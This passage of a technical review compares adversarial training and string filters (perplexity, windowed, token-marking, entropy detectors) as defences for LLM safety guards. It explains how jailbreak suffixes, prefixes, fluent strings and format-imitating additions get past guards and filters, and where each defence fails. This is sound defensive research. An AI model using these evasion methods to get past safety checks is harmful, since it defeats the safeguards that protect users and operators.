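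A larger model is not a substitute for this training, because size does not always help. Among Pythia models without it, the strong search fooled the smallest on nearly 100% of film reviews and the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about fifty times smaller. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise reports that the benefit of size for chat models depends on the type of attack.

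### Longer strings

Fu and colleagues proved a bound that supports training only on short suffixes, though for a very simplified model:

R ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where:

- R is the trained model's average error under attack.
- M_train and M_test are the numbers of adversarial items added to the prompt in training and in the test. They play the part of suffix length.
- N is the number of ordinary items in the prompt.
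- d is the number of features that describe each item.
- O(…) means "at most this, times some constant".

Only the last term contains the suffix lengths, and it depends on the ratio √M_test / M_train. If the attacker makes the suffix four times as long, √M_test doubles, and the developer can keep the ratio the same by doubling M_train. The training length therefore only has to grow with the square root of the attack length.

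The bound describes how the error grows, but it doesn't guarantee that training on 10-token suffixes is enough against 100-token ones. With N = 100 and M_test = 100, the last term (before the unknown constant) is 10,000 for M_train = 10, 625 for M_train = 20 and 16 for M_train = 50. So the square-root rule keeps the bound from getting worse as suffixes grow, but the bound may still be too high to be useful.

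The assumptions are also a long way from a real language model:

- The model has a single layer and is much simpler than a normal transformer. Its task is to predict a number from examples in the prompt, where the true relationship is linear.
- The attacker adds examples and can shift each one by a limited distance. A real attacker swaps tokens.
- Training starts from specially chosen weights, goes on for ever, and minimises a formula that is an upper bound on the real loss.
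- The suffix can't be much longer than the original prompt.

The last assumption excludes cases that an input guard could easily face, such as a suffix of 120 tokens after a request of 15.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When training and testing used the same search method to find suffixes, the attack success rate in all five models rose with the ratio of the square root of the test suffix length to the training suffix length (√M_test / M_train), with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

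The bound isn't specific to refusals, so it is about as applicable to guards as to chat models. The experiments carry over less directly, because an attack on a chat model has to produce a whole harmful answer, while an attack on a guard only has to change a verdict, which may be a single token. Shorter strings might therefore be enough to attack a guard. Howe and colleagues' classifiers provide some evidence that training on short strings protects against longer ones, since they trained on 10 tokens and resisted 25, but the longer strings also came from a weaker search. Repeating Fu and colleagues' grid of lengths on a guard would be straightforward.

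### A different position

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers only on suffixes, then tested them with the string inserted 90% of the way through the text. The larger Pythia spam classifiers kept most of their protection. The smaller ones improved slowly as training continued, or stopped improving. The difficulty of the task also mattered. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, about the size of some guard models, resisted the moved string when it classified spam, but not when it compared conversations for harm.

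Training on suffixes didn't reliably protect models of any size against adversarial strings at the start of the text. This test was run only once for each model because it takes much more compute, but the failure appeared across several tasks.

One possible reason is that these models process text from left to right. A suffix can therefore affect the final verdict but not the model's internal representation of the words before it, whereas a prefix can affect how the model processes every word that follows. If so, there is no reason to expect training on suffixes to teach a classifier to resist prefixes.

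This is a problem for a developer who trains only on suffixes, because the attack in *PRP* uses a universal prefix. Training on strings in several positions might help, but Howe and colleagues' results leave open how well it would work. Searching for prefixes would also make the training take more compute, because a left-to-right model can't reuse its computation for the text that follows a prefix, as it can for the text before a suffix.

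### What each side has to spend

Resistance to a search of 128 steps is worth little if the attacker can afford 10,000. Howe and colleagues therefore estimated how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate on a single text, and how that changes as the developer spends more on training. The relationship was roughly a power law:

attack compute ∝ (training compute)^b, with b below 1 for every model they tested.

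If b were 0.5 (an invented value), doubling the training compute would mean the attacker needed about 41% more compute (a factor of 2^0.5) to keep the same success rate. The attacker's compute would therefore grow more slowly than the developer's. The exponent was even less favourable to the developer when the attacker moved the string or changed the search method.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach the same robustness, although each round took more compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, but attackers were still ahead against the largest classifiers, which had 11.6 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues say that defenders could eventually have the advantage if the trend continues beyond that size. Many guards are smaller, because a guard has to run on every message and a larger one costs more each time.

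The comparison uses the compute needed to attack one text, but a developer trains the guard only once. This favours the developer, unless an attacker finds a universal string and shares it. Howe and colleagues optimised a separate string for each text, so their estimates don't cover that case. They also note that a developer could use methods that perturb embeddings or hidden activations, which need less compute and might change the exponent.

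### Readable prompts

An attacker can also reword the request instead of adding gibberish. Fu and colleagues tested two such attacks on two of their chat models. After training on 20-token suffixes, the first attack's success rates fell from 76% and 89% to 0%. The second attack's success rate fell from 84% to 42% on one model and from 71% to 25% on the other, and training on longer suffixes gave no consistent further improvement. So training on gibberish can help against readable attacks, but how much seems to depend on the attack.

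The main evidence on how guards handle readable prompts is Young's test of ten public guard models from organisations including Meta, Google and Alibaba. Young used 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones, which mostly presented harmful requests as ordinary business or research. Qwen3Guard 8B, the best guard overall, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 percentage points.

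Those percentages count both missed harmful prompts and blocked harmless ones as errors. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that passes almost everything scores far higher on the public set without being any better at catching harm. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts each guard caught. The ranges in the table cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

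| Guard | Correct, public | Correct, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

This correction barely changes the drop for Qwen3Guard and leaves most of the drop for WildGuard. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the gap of 26 points comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts. The model missed nearly four in five harmful prompts in the public set and did about as badly on the new ones. Granite Guardian's small gap doesn't show especially good generalisation, because the model caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set.

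Young suspects that public test prompts had leaked into the guards' training data. That would explain why the guards that did best on the public prompts lost the most, but, as Young acknowledges, other explanations fit equally well. The new prompts were in a different style, and some may not be clearly harmful. One of Young's examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a good guard might well pass. Young also wrote the new prompts, choosing styles that seemed likely to get past the guards.

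The new set is small, so its results have a margin of error of about 8 points. The fall of more than 50 points is far too large to be explained by that margin, but the 6.5-point gap could be due to chance. Several categories contain only ten prompts, so the results for individual categories are weak evidence.

Separating leakage from difficulty would require new prompts written in the same blunt style as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of those, leakage would be an unlikely explanation, and the problem would be the disguised requests.

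## How do string filters find an adversarial prefix or suffix, and what do they miss?

The simplest string filters compare a text with known adversarial strings. Others look for odd punctuation, calculate how improbable the text is under a language model, or try to mark which words don't belong. Several of these methods catch nearly all gibberish suffixes but do much worse on attacks that read like ordinary text. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate filter can raise a hundred false alarms for every attack it catches.

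### Known strings

An exact-match filter keeps a list of adversarial strings and flags any text that contains one. It needs almost no computation and hardly ever flags harmless text, because nobody types the same 20 gibberish tokens by accident, though someone might paste them to ask what they are. It works best on universal strings that have circulated widely. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, think chat services probably already block one widely published suffix.

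There are too many possible adversarial strings to list. Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) collected 419,429 distinct suffixes from three related attack programs to train the detector in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*. A filter can search a list of that size quickly, but the same programs can always produce more. Small changes also defeat exact matching. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing one token in a 20-token string gives about 640,000 variants, and an exact match for the original string catches none of them.

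Fuzzy matching catches those variants. The filter counts how many tokens it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn part of the text into a listed string, and flags the text if the count is low. Allowing one edit catches all 640,000 variants. But a new search for an adversarial string usually produces one that has little in common with any on the list. The developer can't solve this by allowing more edits, because at 20 edits every text matches every 20-token string. Kanwat compared a fixed list of patterns with adversarial training on the same attacks.

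### Hand-written patterns

A developer can also write rules for what adversarial strings tend to look like. *Perplexity Filter*, a documentation page from an open-source project, describes a filter that reads the last 72 characters of a prompt. It measures the share of punctuation (the default limit is 25%), looks for tokens that mix punctuation with letters and digits, and checks how predictably letters, digits and symbols follow one another. The filter skips prompts shorter than 40 characters and is off by default.

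These rules can catch strings that nobody has seen before, but they also catch harmless technical text. The spreadsheet formula =SUM(B2:B14)/COUNT(B2:B14) is 31% punctuation, so a question that ends in a long formula could exceed the limit. The documentation advises raising the limit if the filter blocks technical strings, but a higher limit also lets more adversarial strings through. Since this filter checks only the end of the prompt, it will miss a prefix unless the whole prompt is very short.

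*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes counting characters per token, another rule that takes little compute. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, give a single token to strings that appear often in their training data. Ordinary words therefore need few tokens, while encoded or encrypted text breaks into many short ones. In an invented example, a 60-character sentence might take 12 tokens, or five characters each, and its encoded version 40 tokens, or 1.5 characters each. The method targets encoded messages and may work less well on optimised suffixes, because the search builds them from the tokenizer's vocabulary, which includes many whole words.

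### Perplexity of the whole text

Instead of writing rules for odd text, a developer can let a language model judge how odd a text is. The standard measure is perplexity:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ ln p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) ), summed over i = 1, …, t

where t is the number of tokens in the text x, and p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it.

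A token's surprisal is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is its probability. A token with a probability of 1 in 20 has a surprisal of about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 8,100 has about 9. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, so if every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The filter flags text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

Perplexity measures how unusual a text's wording is, which has little to do with its meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" has 237, although they mean opposite things. "This film is goodd" has 1,045, so one typo can push a harmless four-word sentence past a threshold of 1,000.

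A threshold also works only with the model that the developer used to set it. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable. It proposes measuring perplexity with an n-gram model, which predicts each token from the few before it by looking up how often such sequences occur.

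Alon and Kamfonas measured the GPT-2 perplexity of 1,407 prompts generated with a suffix search, 79 jailbreaks written by hand, and about 175,000 harmless prompts. Nearly 90% of the generated prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Apart from those that still contained the search's placeholder starting string, all were above 200. But some harmless prompts had perplexities ten times as high as the attacks. These were mostly single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

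Harmless prompts with extreme perplexities are usually very short, but an attack can't be, because an optimised suffix adds many tokens. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on only two features, perplexity and token count. It combines many small decision trees, so it can learn, for example, that a perplexity of 2,000 is suspicious in a prompt of 60 tokens but normal in a prompt of three.

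They scored the detectors with F2, a measure that penalises one missed attack as heavily as four false alarms.

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, without handwritten jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The two-number classifier caught 355 of the 359 optimised attacks in the test set, and its F2 scores imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 harmless prompts. The same calculation suggests that the threshold of 1,000 caught roughly 330 to 340 of the attacks and raised between 20 and 90 false alarms. Adding length therefore reduced both missed attacks and false alarms, presumably because the classifier could be stricter with long prompts and more lenient with short ones.

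The classifier missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the test set. They read like normal English, so neither their perplexity nor their length stood out. Most of the harmless prompts came from research datasets, and Alon and Kamfonas say data closer to real conversations would have been better.

### Perplexity in a window

Averaging over the whole text gives an attacker an easy way to hide a suffix, because ordinary text around it dilutes its surprisal. Suppose ordinary tokens have a surprisal of 3 nats and the 20 tokens of a suffix have 9. In a 200-token prompt, the average is (180 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 200 = 3.6 nats, which gives a perplexity of about 37. Without the suffix, it would be 20. The effect of the suffix shrinks further as the prompt gets longer:

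| Prompt length, including the suffix | Perplexity of the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 221 |
| 200 tokens | 37 |
| 1,000 tokens | 23 |

A windowed filter divides the text into short windows of tokens, calculates the perplexity of each window and flags the text if any window exceeds the threshold. A window that lies entirely within the suffix has an average surprisal of 9 nats and a perplexity of about 8,100, however long the rest of the prompt is.

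The window length has to suit the length of the adversarial string. If a 10-token window contains a 5-token suffix and five ordinary tokens, the average is 6 nats per token and the perplexity is only about 400. If the suffix is split across two windows, both windows score even lower. Very short windows avoid this problem, but a single rare name or typo can then trigger the filter.

Checking a prompt in windows also creates more chances for a false alarm. If each window of harmless text had a 0.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt with 20 windows would have a 9.5% chance of triggering the filter. The developer has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms down.

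In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both versions of the perplexity filter on five chat models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. Each model calculated the perplexity of its own prompts. The attacker had optimised 20-token suffixes to make the models answer harmful requests. The threshold for the whole-prompt filter was the highest perplexity of any request in a standard collection of harmful requests without suffixes. The windowed filter used 10-token windows, and its threshold was the highest perplexity of any window in those requests.

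The windowed filter caught every suffix. The whole-text filter let through 1% of the suffixes for one model and none for the other four. The attacks targeted chat models instead of guards, but similar searches against a guard should produce equally odd strings.

False alarms were the main problem. The table gives the share of harmless instructions that each filter flagged. The instructions come from AlpacaEval, a collection used to test chat models.

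| Model | Whole text | 10-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues concluded that blocking about one harmless prompt in ten would be unacceptable. The rate may be that high partly because they based the threshold on the most unusual wording in a set of plain English requests, whereas real users also send code, lists and half-finished sentences. A threshold based on real users' prompts would raise fewer false alarms but might miss some suffixes.

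When the attacker also aimed for low perplexity, with modest emphasis on that goal, the strings almost always passed the whole-text filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The attack also became much weaker, succeeding 32% of the time against the undefended model, roughly the rate for harmful requests with no string. More emphasis on low perplexity lowered the success rate further.

Strings shorter than 20 tokens worked better for the attacker. With 10 tokens, the attack succeeded 52% of the time and 32% of the strings passed the windowed filter. With 5 tokens, those figures were 34% and 27%. If passing the filter and fooling the model were independent, about 17% of attempts with 10-token strings would do both, compared with 6% for 20-token strings.

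Jain and colleagues cautiously concluded that the search programs available in 2023 struggled to make a string both effective and ordinary-looking. Other researchers have since built programs to do this, so these results are a poor guide to how well a perplexity filter would work today.

### Marking the suspicious part

A filter that locates the start and end of the added string can delete it and pass the rest to the guard model. If the cut is exact, the guard classifies the original text.

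Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, mark each token as ordinary or adversarial. They assume that an adversarial token is a random pick from the vocabulary, and that adversarial tokens come in runs. Their method gives each token a label c_i, which is 0 for ordinary and 1 for adversarial, and chooses the labels that minimise

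Σ [ (1 − c_i) · a_i + c_i · b ] + λ · Σ |c_{i+1} − c_i| + μ · Σ c_i

where:

- a_i is the surprisal of token i under a language model.
- b is the surprisal of a random pick, which is the logarithm of the number of printable tokens.
- λ is a penalty for each switch between ordinary and adversarial, which favours unbroken runs.
- μ makes the method more or less willing to mark tokens as adversarial. A negative value makes it more willing.

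With about 50,000 printable tokens, b is 10.8. Hu and colleagues use λ = 20 and μ = −1 by default, so each marked token adds 9.8 to the total, and each switch between marked and unmarked tokens adds 20. If a prompt ends in a suffix of 20 tokens with a surprisal of 12 nats each, marking them all subtracts 20 × 2.2 = 44 from the total and adds 20 for the one switch at the start of the suffix, so the method marks it. A single rare word with a surprisal of 15 nats in the middle of normal text stays unmarked, because marking it would subtract about 5 and add 40 for two switches.

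The penalty also makes the method miss short adversarial strings. Labelling a 5-token suffix at 12 nats per token as adversarial would reduce the loss by only 11 nats, which is less than the penalty for the switch. At these settings, the method would also miss a suffix of any length at 9 nats per token, because each token has a lower loss when labelled as ordinary text. A windowed filter would give this suffix a perplexity of 8,100.

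Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 prompts with an optimised suffix and 107 prompts without one. It classified every prompt correctly, even with the smallest GPT-2, which runs on an ordinary processor. It found 98% of the adversarial tokens, and 89% of the tokens it marked were adversarial. With Llama 2 13B and tuned settings, both figures were above 99%.

The perfect score may overstate how well the method works, because all the suffixes came from one attack program and the clean prompts were plain English requests, which are easy to tell from gibberish. Even with no false alarms in 107 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 3%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on adversarial strings having high perplexity and coming in runs, and that it might need revising if attackers change how they generate them.

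Khachaturov and Mullins trained a detector instead. One small model splits the prompt into pieces about the length of a sentence. A second model, trained on their collection of adversarial suffixes and on ordinary instructions, labels each piece as adversarial or harmless. The filter deletes the pieces labelled adversarial and sends the rest to the base model, which should refuse the harmful request. The two models together have 387 million parameters, far fewer than most guards.

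To test the filter, they gave the attacker 20 suffixes for each harmful request and counted a success if any of them worked.

| Base model | Attack success without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, first suffix generator | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, improved generator | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | 18.4% | 3.9% |

These reductions are large, but the result for GPT-3.5 doesn't fit the paper's summary, which gives a remaining success rate below 4%. The filter also reduced the success rate of two techniques that get past whole-text perplexity filters, from about 80% to 16–18% against GPT-3.5.

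The attacks that still succeeded show that removing only part of a suffix may not be enough. The filter removed the whole suffix and left the original request intact in 76.4% of cases. In 2.9%, it deleted the request as well. In one failure with GPT-3.5, the filter left two ordinary words from the suffix, and these were enough to get a harmful answer. A guard model might be just as sensitive to leftover words, but the experiment didn't include one.

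The test suffixes also came from the same family of generators as the training suffixes, so the results don't show how the filter would handle a type of attack left out of training. Khachaturov and Mullins leave adversarial prefixes to future work, along with adversarial strings scattered through the prompt. Their filter ignores a single suspicious piece of the prompt with harmless pieces on both sides, because such pieces were nearly always false alarms in their experiments.

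Deleting text can damage harmless prompts without anyone noticing. With the filter, accuracy on five standard tests mostly changed by less than two points, but it fell by 3.0 to 3.4 points on a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage and by 3.9 to 5.1 points on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. If the filter deletes a line of code from a question, the user may just get a wrong answer, with no sign that something went wrong, as there would be with a refusal. The filter can avoid this problem by raising a warning instead of deleting anything.

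Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check deletes every possible ending of the prompt in turn and runs a safety check on each remainder, so it works without first identifying which part is suspicious.

### A filter in use

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library for adding safety checks to chat systems, includes a perplexity check for adversarial prefixes and suffixes. According to the documentation page *Jailbreak Protection*, the check uses GPT-2 Large to calculate the perplexity of the beginning and end of each prompt longer than 20 words, and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. The word minimum serves the same purpose as the token count in Alon and Kamfonas's classifier, since very short prompts often have extreme perplexities.

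NVIDIA reports that the check catches 49 of 50 optimised strings and flags 0.04% of harmless prompts. The first result is weak evidence of how the check performs on new strings, because the threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 strings, which guaranteed that it would catch 49. If the 50 were a random sample of what the attack program produces, the expected miss rate on new strings would be about 4%, twice the 2% in the test. The 0.04% comes from a mostly English dataset, and NVIDIA warns of significantly more false alarms on code and other languages.

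The library also offers a check that divides the length of the prompt by its perplexity and flags high values. It therefore flags long, predictable text, whereas a perplexity filter flags unpredictable text. It is meant to catch jailbreaks that people write as long stories or instructions. At the default threshold it catches 31% of jailbreaks and flags 7.4% of harmless prompts, so it would be hard to use for blocking.

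The checks take about 115 milliseconds per prompt on a GPU when they run on their own server, but about two seconds on a CPU. If that server is unreachable, the library lets the prompt through and records the failure only in its log, so a chat service could lose this protection for days before its operators notice.

Both checks run only on the user's prompt. To catch strings like those in the *PRP* attack, a developer could also run a perplexity filter on responses, but should calculate perplexity with a model that hasn't seen the prompt. If the prompt has led the base model to repeat an odd string, that string will probably be quite predictable to the base model, so its perplexity will look normal.

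### Attacks that read like ordinary text

Newer attack programs try to produce suffixes that are readable as well as effective. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, built a test of perplexity filters against these suffixes. They collected 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attack programs, including some suffixes also optimised to get past Llama Guard. They also chose 1,012 harmless prompts, including questions in many languages, whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks.

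On this test, whole-text perplexity did slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.46 for Llama 2 7B. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. The best windowed filter did better, with an F1 score of 0.74. The test was deliberately hard, with a larger share of odd-looking harmless prompts than ordinary traffic, but it shows that perplexity alone isn't enough to detect attacks once attackers make their strings fluent.

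Their own detector uses entropy instead. Surprisal measures how unexpected a token was, whereas entropy measures how unsure the language model was before it saw the token. A fluent suffix may contain no very surprising tokens and still keep the model unsure of what comes next for longer than usual. The detector works in three steps:

1. It measures the typical entropy and its spread on the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the developer places before every conversation.
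2. For each token of the user's prompt, it calculates Z_t, the number of spreads by which the entropy lies above or below the typical value.
3. It keeps a running total, W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t), and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

In ordinary text, positive and negative values of Z_t should roughly cancel out, and the total keeps returning to zero. As an invented example, if a suffix raises Z_t to 0.8 on average and h is 10, the alarm comes after 13 tokens. The last time the total was at zero gives an estimate of where the suffix starts.

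This detector reached an F1 score of 0.82 and an AUROC of 0.88 on Llama 2 7B, and its F1 score was higher than the best windowed filter's on all six models tested. It also located the suffix more accurately, with 79.6% of its alarms falling inside it, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed filters. But on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, an F1 score of 0.82 means it misclassifies roughly one prompt in five or six, which is far too many for a filter that blocks prompts on its own.

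An attack that adds no string is even harder to detect. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity filter for Google's Gemini models against instructions hidden in material the model reads. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings, but poorly against one that writes normal sentences. According to the paper, the filter is also likely to have high false-positive rates on code, web addresses and mathematics.

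The most extreme example is an August 2026 audit, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), in which a perplexity filter flagged none of 100 jailbreak prompts at any of five thresholds. The prompts came mostly from public forums and code repositories. They used devices such as role-play and invented scenarios, and none needed a special string. The audit covered six open-weight models, giving 3,000 records across the five thresholds, of which 346 were successful jailbreaks.

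The 3,000 records are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse the same 100 prompts across six models and five thresholds. They also come from a test of a filter with a 10-token window, rather than the two-number classifier of Alon and Kamfonas. The result is still expected, since Alon and Kamfonas had already reported that their method fails on handwritten jailbreaks, and Pratap and colleagues accept that these attacks fall outside the filter's stated scope. The prompts had perplexities in the harmless range or below it, so no threshold could catch them without also flagging most ordinary prompts.

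In the audit, the average attack success rate was 11.5% in the runs with the perplexity filter and 13.3% in the runs with no defence. For one model, Phi-4, it was 11% with the filter and 24% without. The filter never fired, so it can't have caused either difference, but a reader who saw only the success rates might have credited it with both.

### How many alarms are real?

Most tests of filters use similar numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, but real traffic contains very few attacks. Suppose a chat service receives a million prompts, of which 100 contain an adversarial string. A filter that catches 95 of them and has a false-positive rate of 1% would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, would be real.

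In general, the share of alarms that are real is

π · r / (π · r + (1 − π) · f)

where π is the share of prompts that are attacks, r is the share of attacks that the filter catches and f is its false-positive rate. When attacks are this rare, f matters far more than r. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would raise the share only from 0.94% to 0.99%. The table shows the effect of changing f while the filter still catches 95 attacks.

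| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 8.9% (Jain and colleagues' average for windows) | about 89,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.04% (NVIDIA's figure) | about 400 | 19% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.01%. To confirm such a rate with reasonable confidence, a developer would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a single false alarm, and those prompts would have to resemble what the service's users send.

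These numbers matter most if the filter blocks every prompt it flags. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the service would refuse about 10,000 harmless prompts to stop 95 attacks, which is ten times the limit on refusals that Cunningham and colleagues set for their guard. Jain and colleagues suggest that the filter could also send flagged prompts to further defences and help identify malicious users.

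Counting alarms per user can be more informative than judging each prompt separately, because somebody trying out adversarial strings would trigger the filter repeatedly. If the filter flagged 1% of harmless prompts and false alarms were independent, a harmless user would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of triggering it at least three times in ten prompts. But false alarms aren't independent, because a programmer who pastes code into every prompt, or a person who writes in a language that the filter's model barely knows, could trigger it just as often as an attacker.

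## Which works better on the same attacks, training or filtering?

Training has mostly done better than filtering in tests against the same attacks. Trained guards missed far fewer attacks of unfamiliar kinds, and in the two tests on guard models they also raised fewer false alarms. Filters did better against hidden changes to individual characters, which a program can undo. Both defences often failed when an attacker could try many versions of an attack and keep the one that worked.

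Kanwat (October 2026) ran the closest test of the two proposals from 2024, measuring misses and false alarms for both defences on one guard. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared training and text patterns as defences when the developer has seen only a few examples of an attack. Neither study tested a perplexity filter.

### One guard, two defences

Kanwat's attack appends text that imitates the guard's input format. It leaves the harmful request unchanged, so the base model receives the full request if the guard lets it through. In one case, Shieldstral's score fell from 0.999 to 0.023.

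The filter checked each text against a fixed English list of labels and chat markers. It flagged any text that contained one of them and sent the rest to the untrained guard. Kanwat also built a version that used the same list to split a text into parts. The untrained guard scored each part and the whole text, and the highest score counted. This version raises fewer false alarms than flagging every match, but it needs an extra pass through the guard for each part.

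Kanwat trained on 5,000 harmful and harmless texts, using each one once unchanged and twice with additions, nearly all of them attacks. The training set also included 1,250 harmless texts with a structure a little like the attack's, such as forms, chat logs and lists of questions and answers. A program assembled the attacks from prepared pieces, so the training, unlike the min-max objective, needed no search for the worst string. One run took 17 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, but training against optimised strings would have taken far longer.

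### Training towards the highest score

Kanwat calls the training method segment-max self-distillation. The guard doesn't learn from labels that people wrote. It learns from the scores of the original guard, whose weights stay fixed. The target for a text x with parts p_1, …, p_k is

t(x) = max( s_0(x), s_0(p_1), …, s_0(p_k) )

where s_0 is the score that the original guard gives to a text on its own. In an attacked text, the parts are the original text and the harmless or harmful material that the attack adds. A text without an attack has no parts, so its target is the original guard's score.

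The table gives four invented examples.

| Text | First part alone | Added part alone | Whole text | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, harmless addition | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Harmless request, harmless addition | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Harmless request, harmful addition | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Two parts that are harmful only together | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

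The first row is a successful attack, because the guard gives the whole text a score of only 0.03. The loss for a score s and a target t is −t ln(s) − (1 − t) ln(1 − s), which comes to 3.40 here. If training raises the score to 0.60, the loss falls to 0.52, and at the target of 0.97 it reaches its minimum of 0.13. At 0.999 the loss rises again to 0.21, so training also discourages scores above the target.

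The second row keeps the guard from treating the added text itself as a sign of harm. The fourth row shows why the formula includes the whole text, since neither part would seem harmful alone.

The developer needs to know where the prefix, request and suffix begin and end only during training, and has this information because the developer's own program joined them. The finished guard reads a text in one pass and doesn't need a list of patterns. But it can't learn to recognise harm better than the original guard. If the original guard gives a dangerous request a score of 0.10, the new guard learns to give it about 0.10 as well.

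### New attacks and harmless text

Kanwat held out whole categories of attack format from training, along with half of the wording for the added text. The table compares the defences on familiar kinds of attack, on held-out attacks, and on two sets of harmless text. The ranges come from two training runs.

| Defence | Bypass, familiar attacks | Bypass, held-out attacks | Structured harmless text flagged | Mixed harmless text flagged |
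|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 75.0% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Pattern detector | 0.0% | 23.2% | 58.6% | 5.9% |
| Highest score of listed parts | 0.0% | 23.4% | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Segment-max training | 1.0–1.8% | 0.8–1.6% | 5.0% | 5.2–5.3% |

The detector caught all the familiar attacks, while the trained guard missed one or two in a hundred. But on held-out attacks, the detector missed about 15 to 30 times as many as the trained guard.

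The detector missed only attacks whose patterns weren't on its list. Two held-out kinds of attack that used languages other than English got past it 97.2% and 88.4% of the time. They made up about a quarter of the test. Without them, the detector's bypass rate would have been zero, and in a test of only such attacks it would have been above 90%. Its 23.2% bypass rate therefore depends mostly on how many unlisted patterns Kanwat put in the test, as the paper acknowledges.

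The comparison is also slightly unfair to the detector. One of the two languages appeared in the training attacks, in other formats, but the detector's list covered only English. A developer who had seen the training attacks would probably have added that language to the list. The detector's bypass rate would then have fallen to roughly 11%, still about seven times the trained guard's worst result.

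The defence in the third row of the table helps to show what training adds. It computes the same maximum as the training target, using the original guard and the detector's list. It failed on almost exactly the same attacks as the detector because it couldn't separate parts it didn't recognise. The guard trained on texts with known parts handled formats it had never seen, so it had learned something more general than the list.

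The false alarms on structured text could rule out the detector for many services. Without the guard, it flagged 54.8% of the harmless structured texts. If 2% of a service's harmless messages looked like these (an invented figure), the detector would refuse about 1.1% of all harmless messages, 11 times the 0.1% limit that Cunningham and colleagues set for their guard. The detector added no false alarms on the mixed set, so a developer who tested it only on such text would have missed the problem.

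The trained guard's 5.0% false-alarm rate may be a little low, because Kanwat made the structured test texts from the same nine templates as the harmless training texts, with different content filled in. An unfamiliar type of form or log might cause more false alarms. But the untrained guard flagged 5.8% of the same set, so training didn't increase false alarms there.

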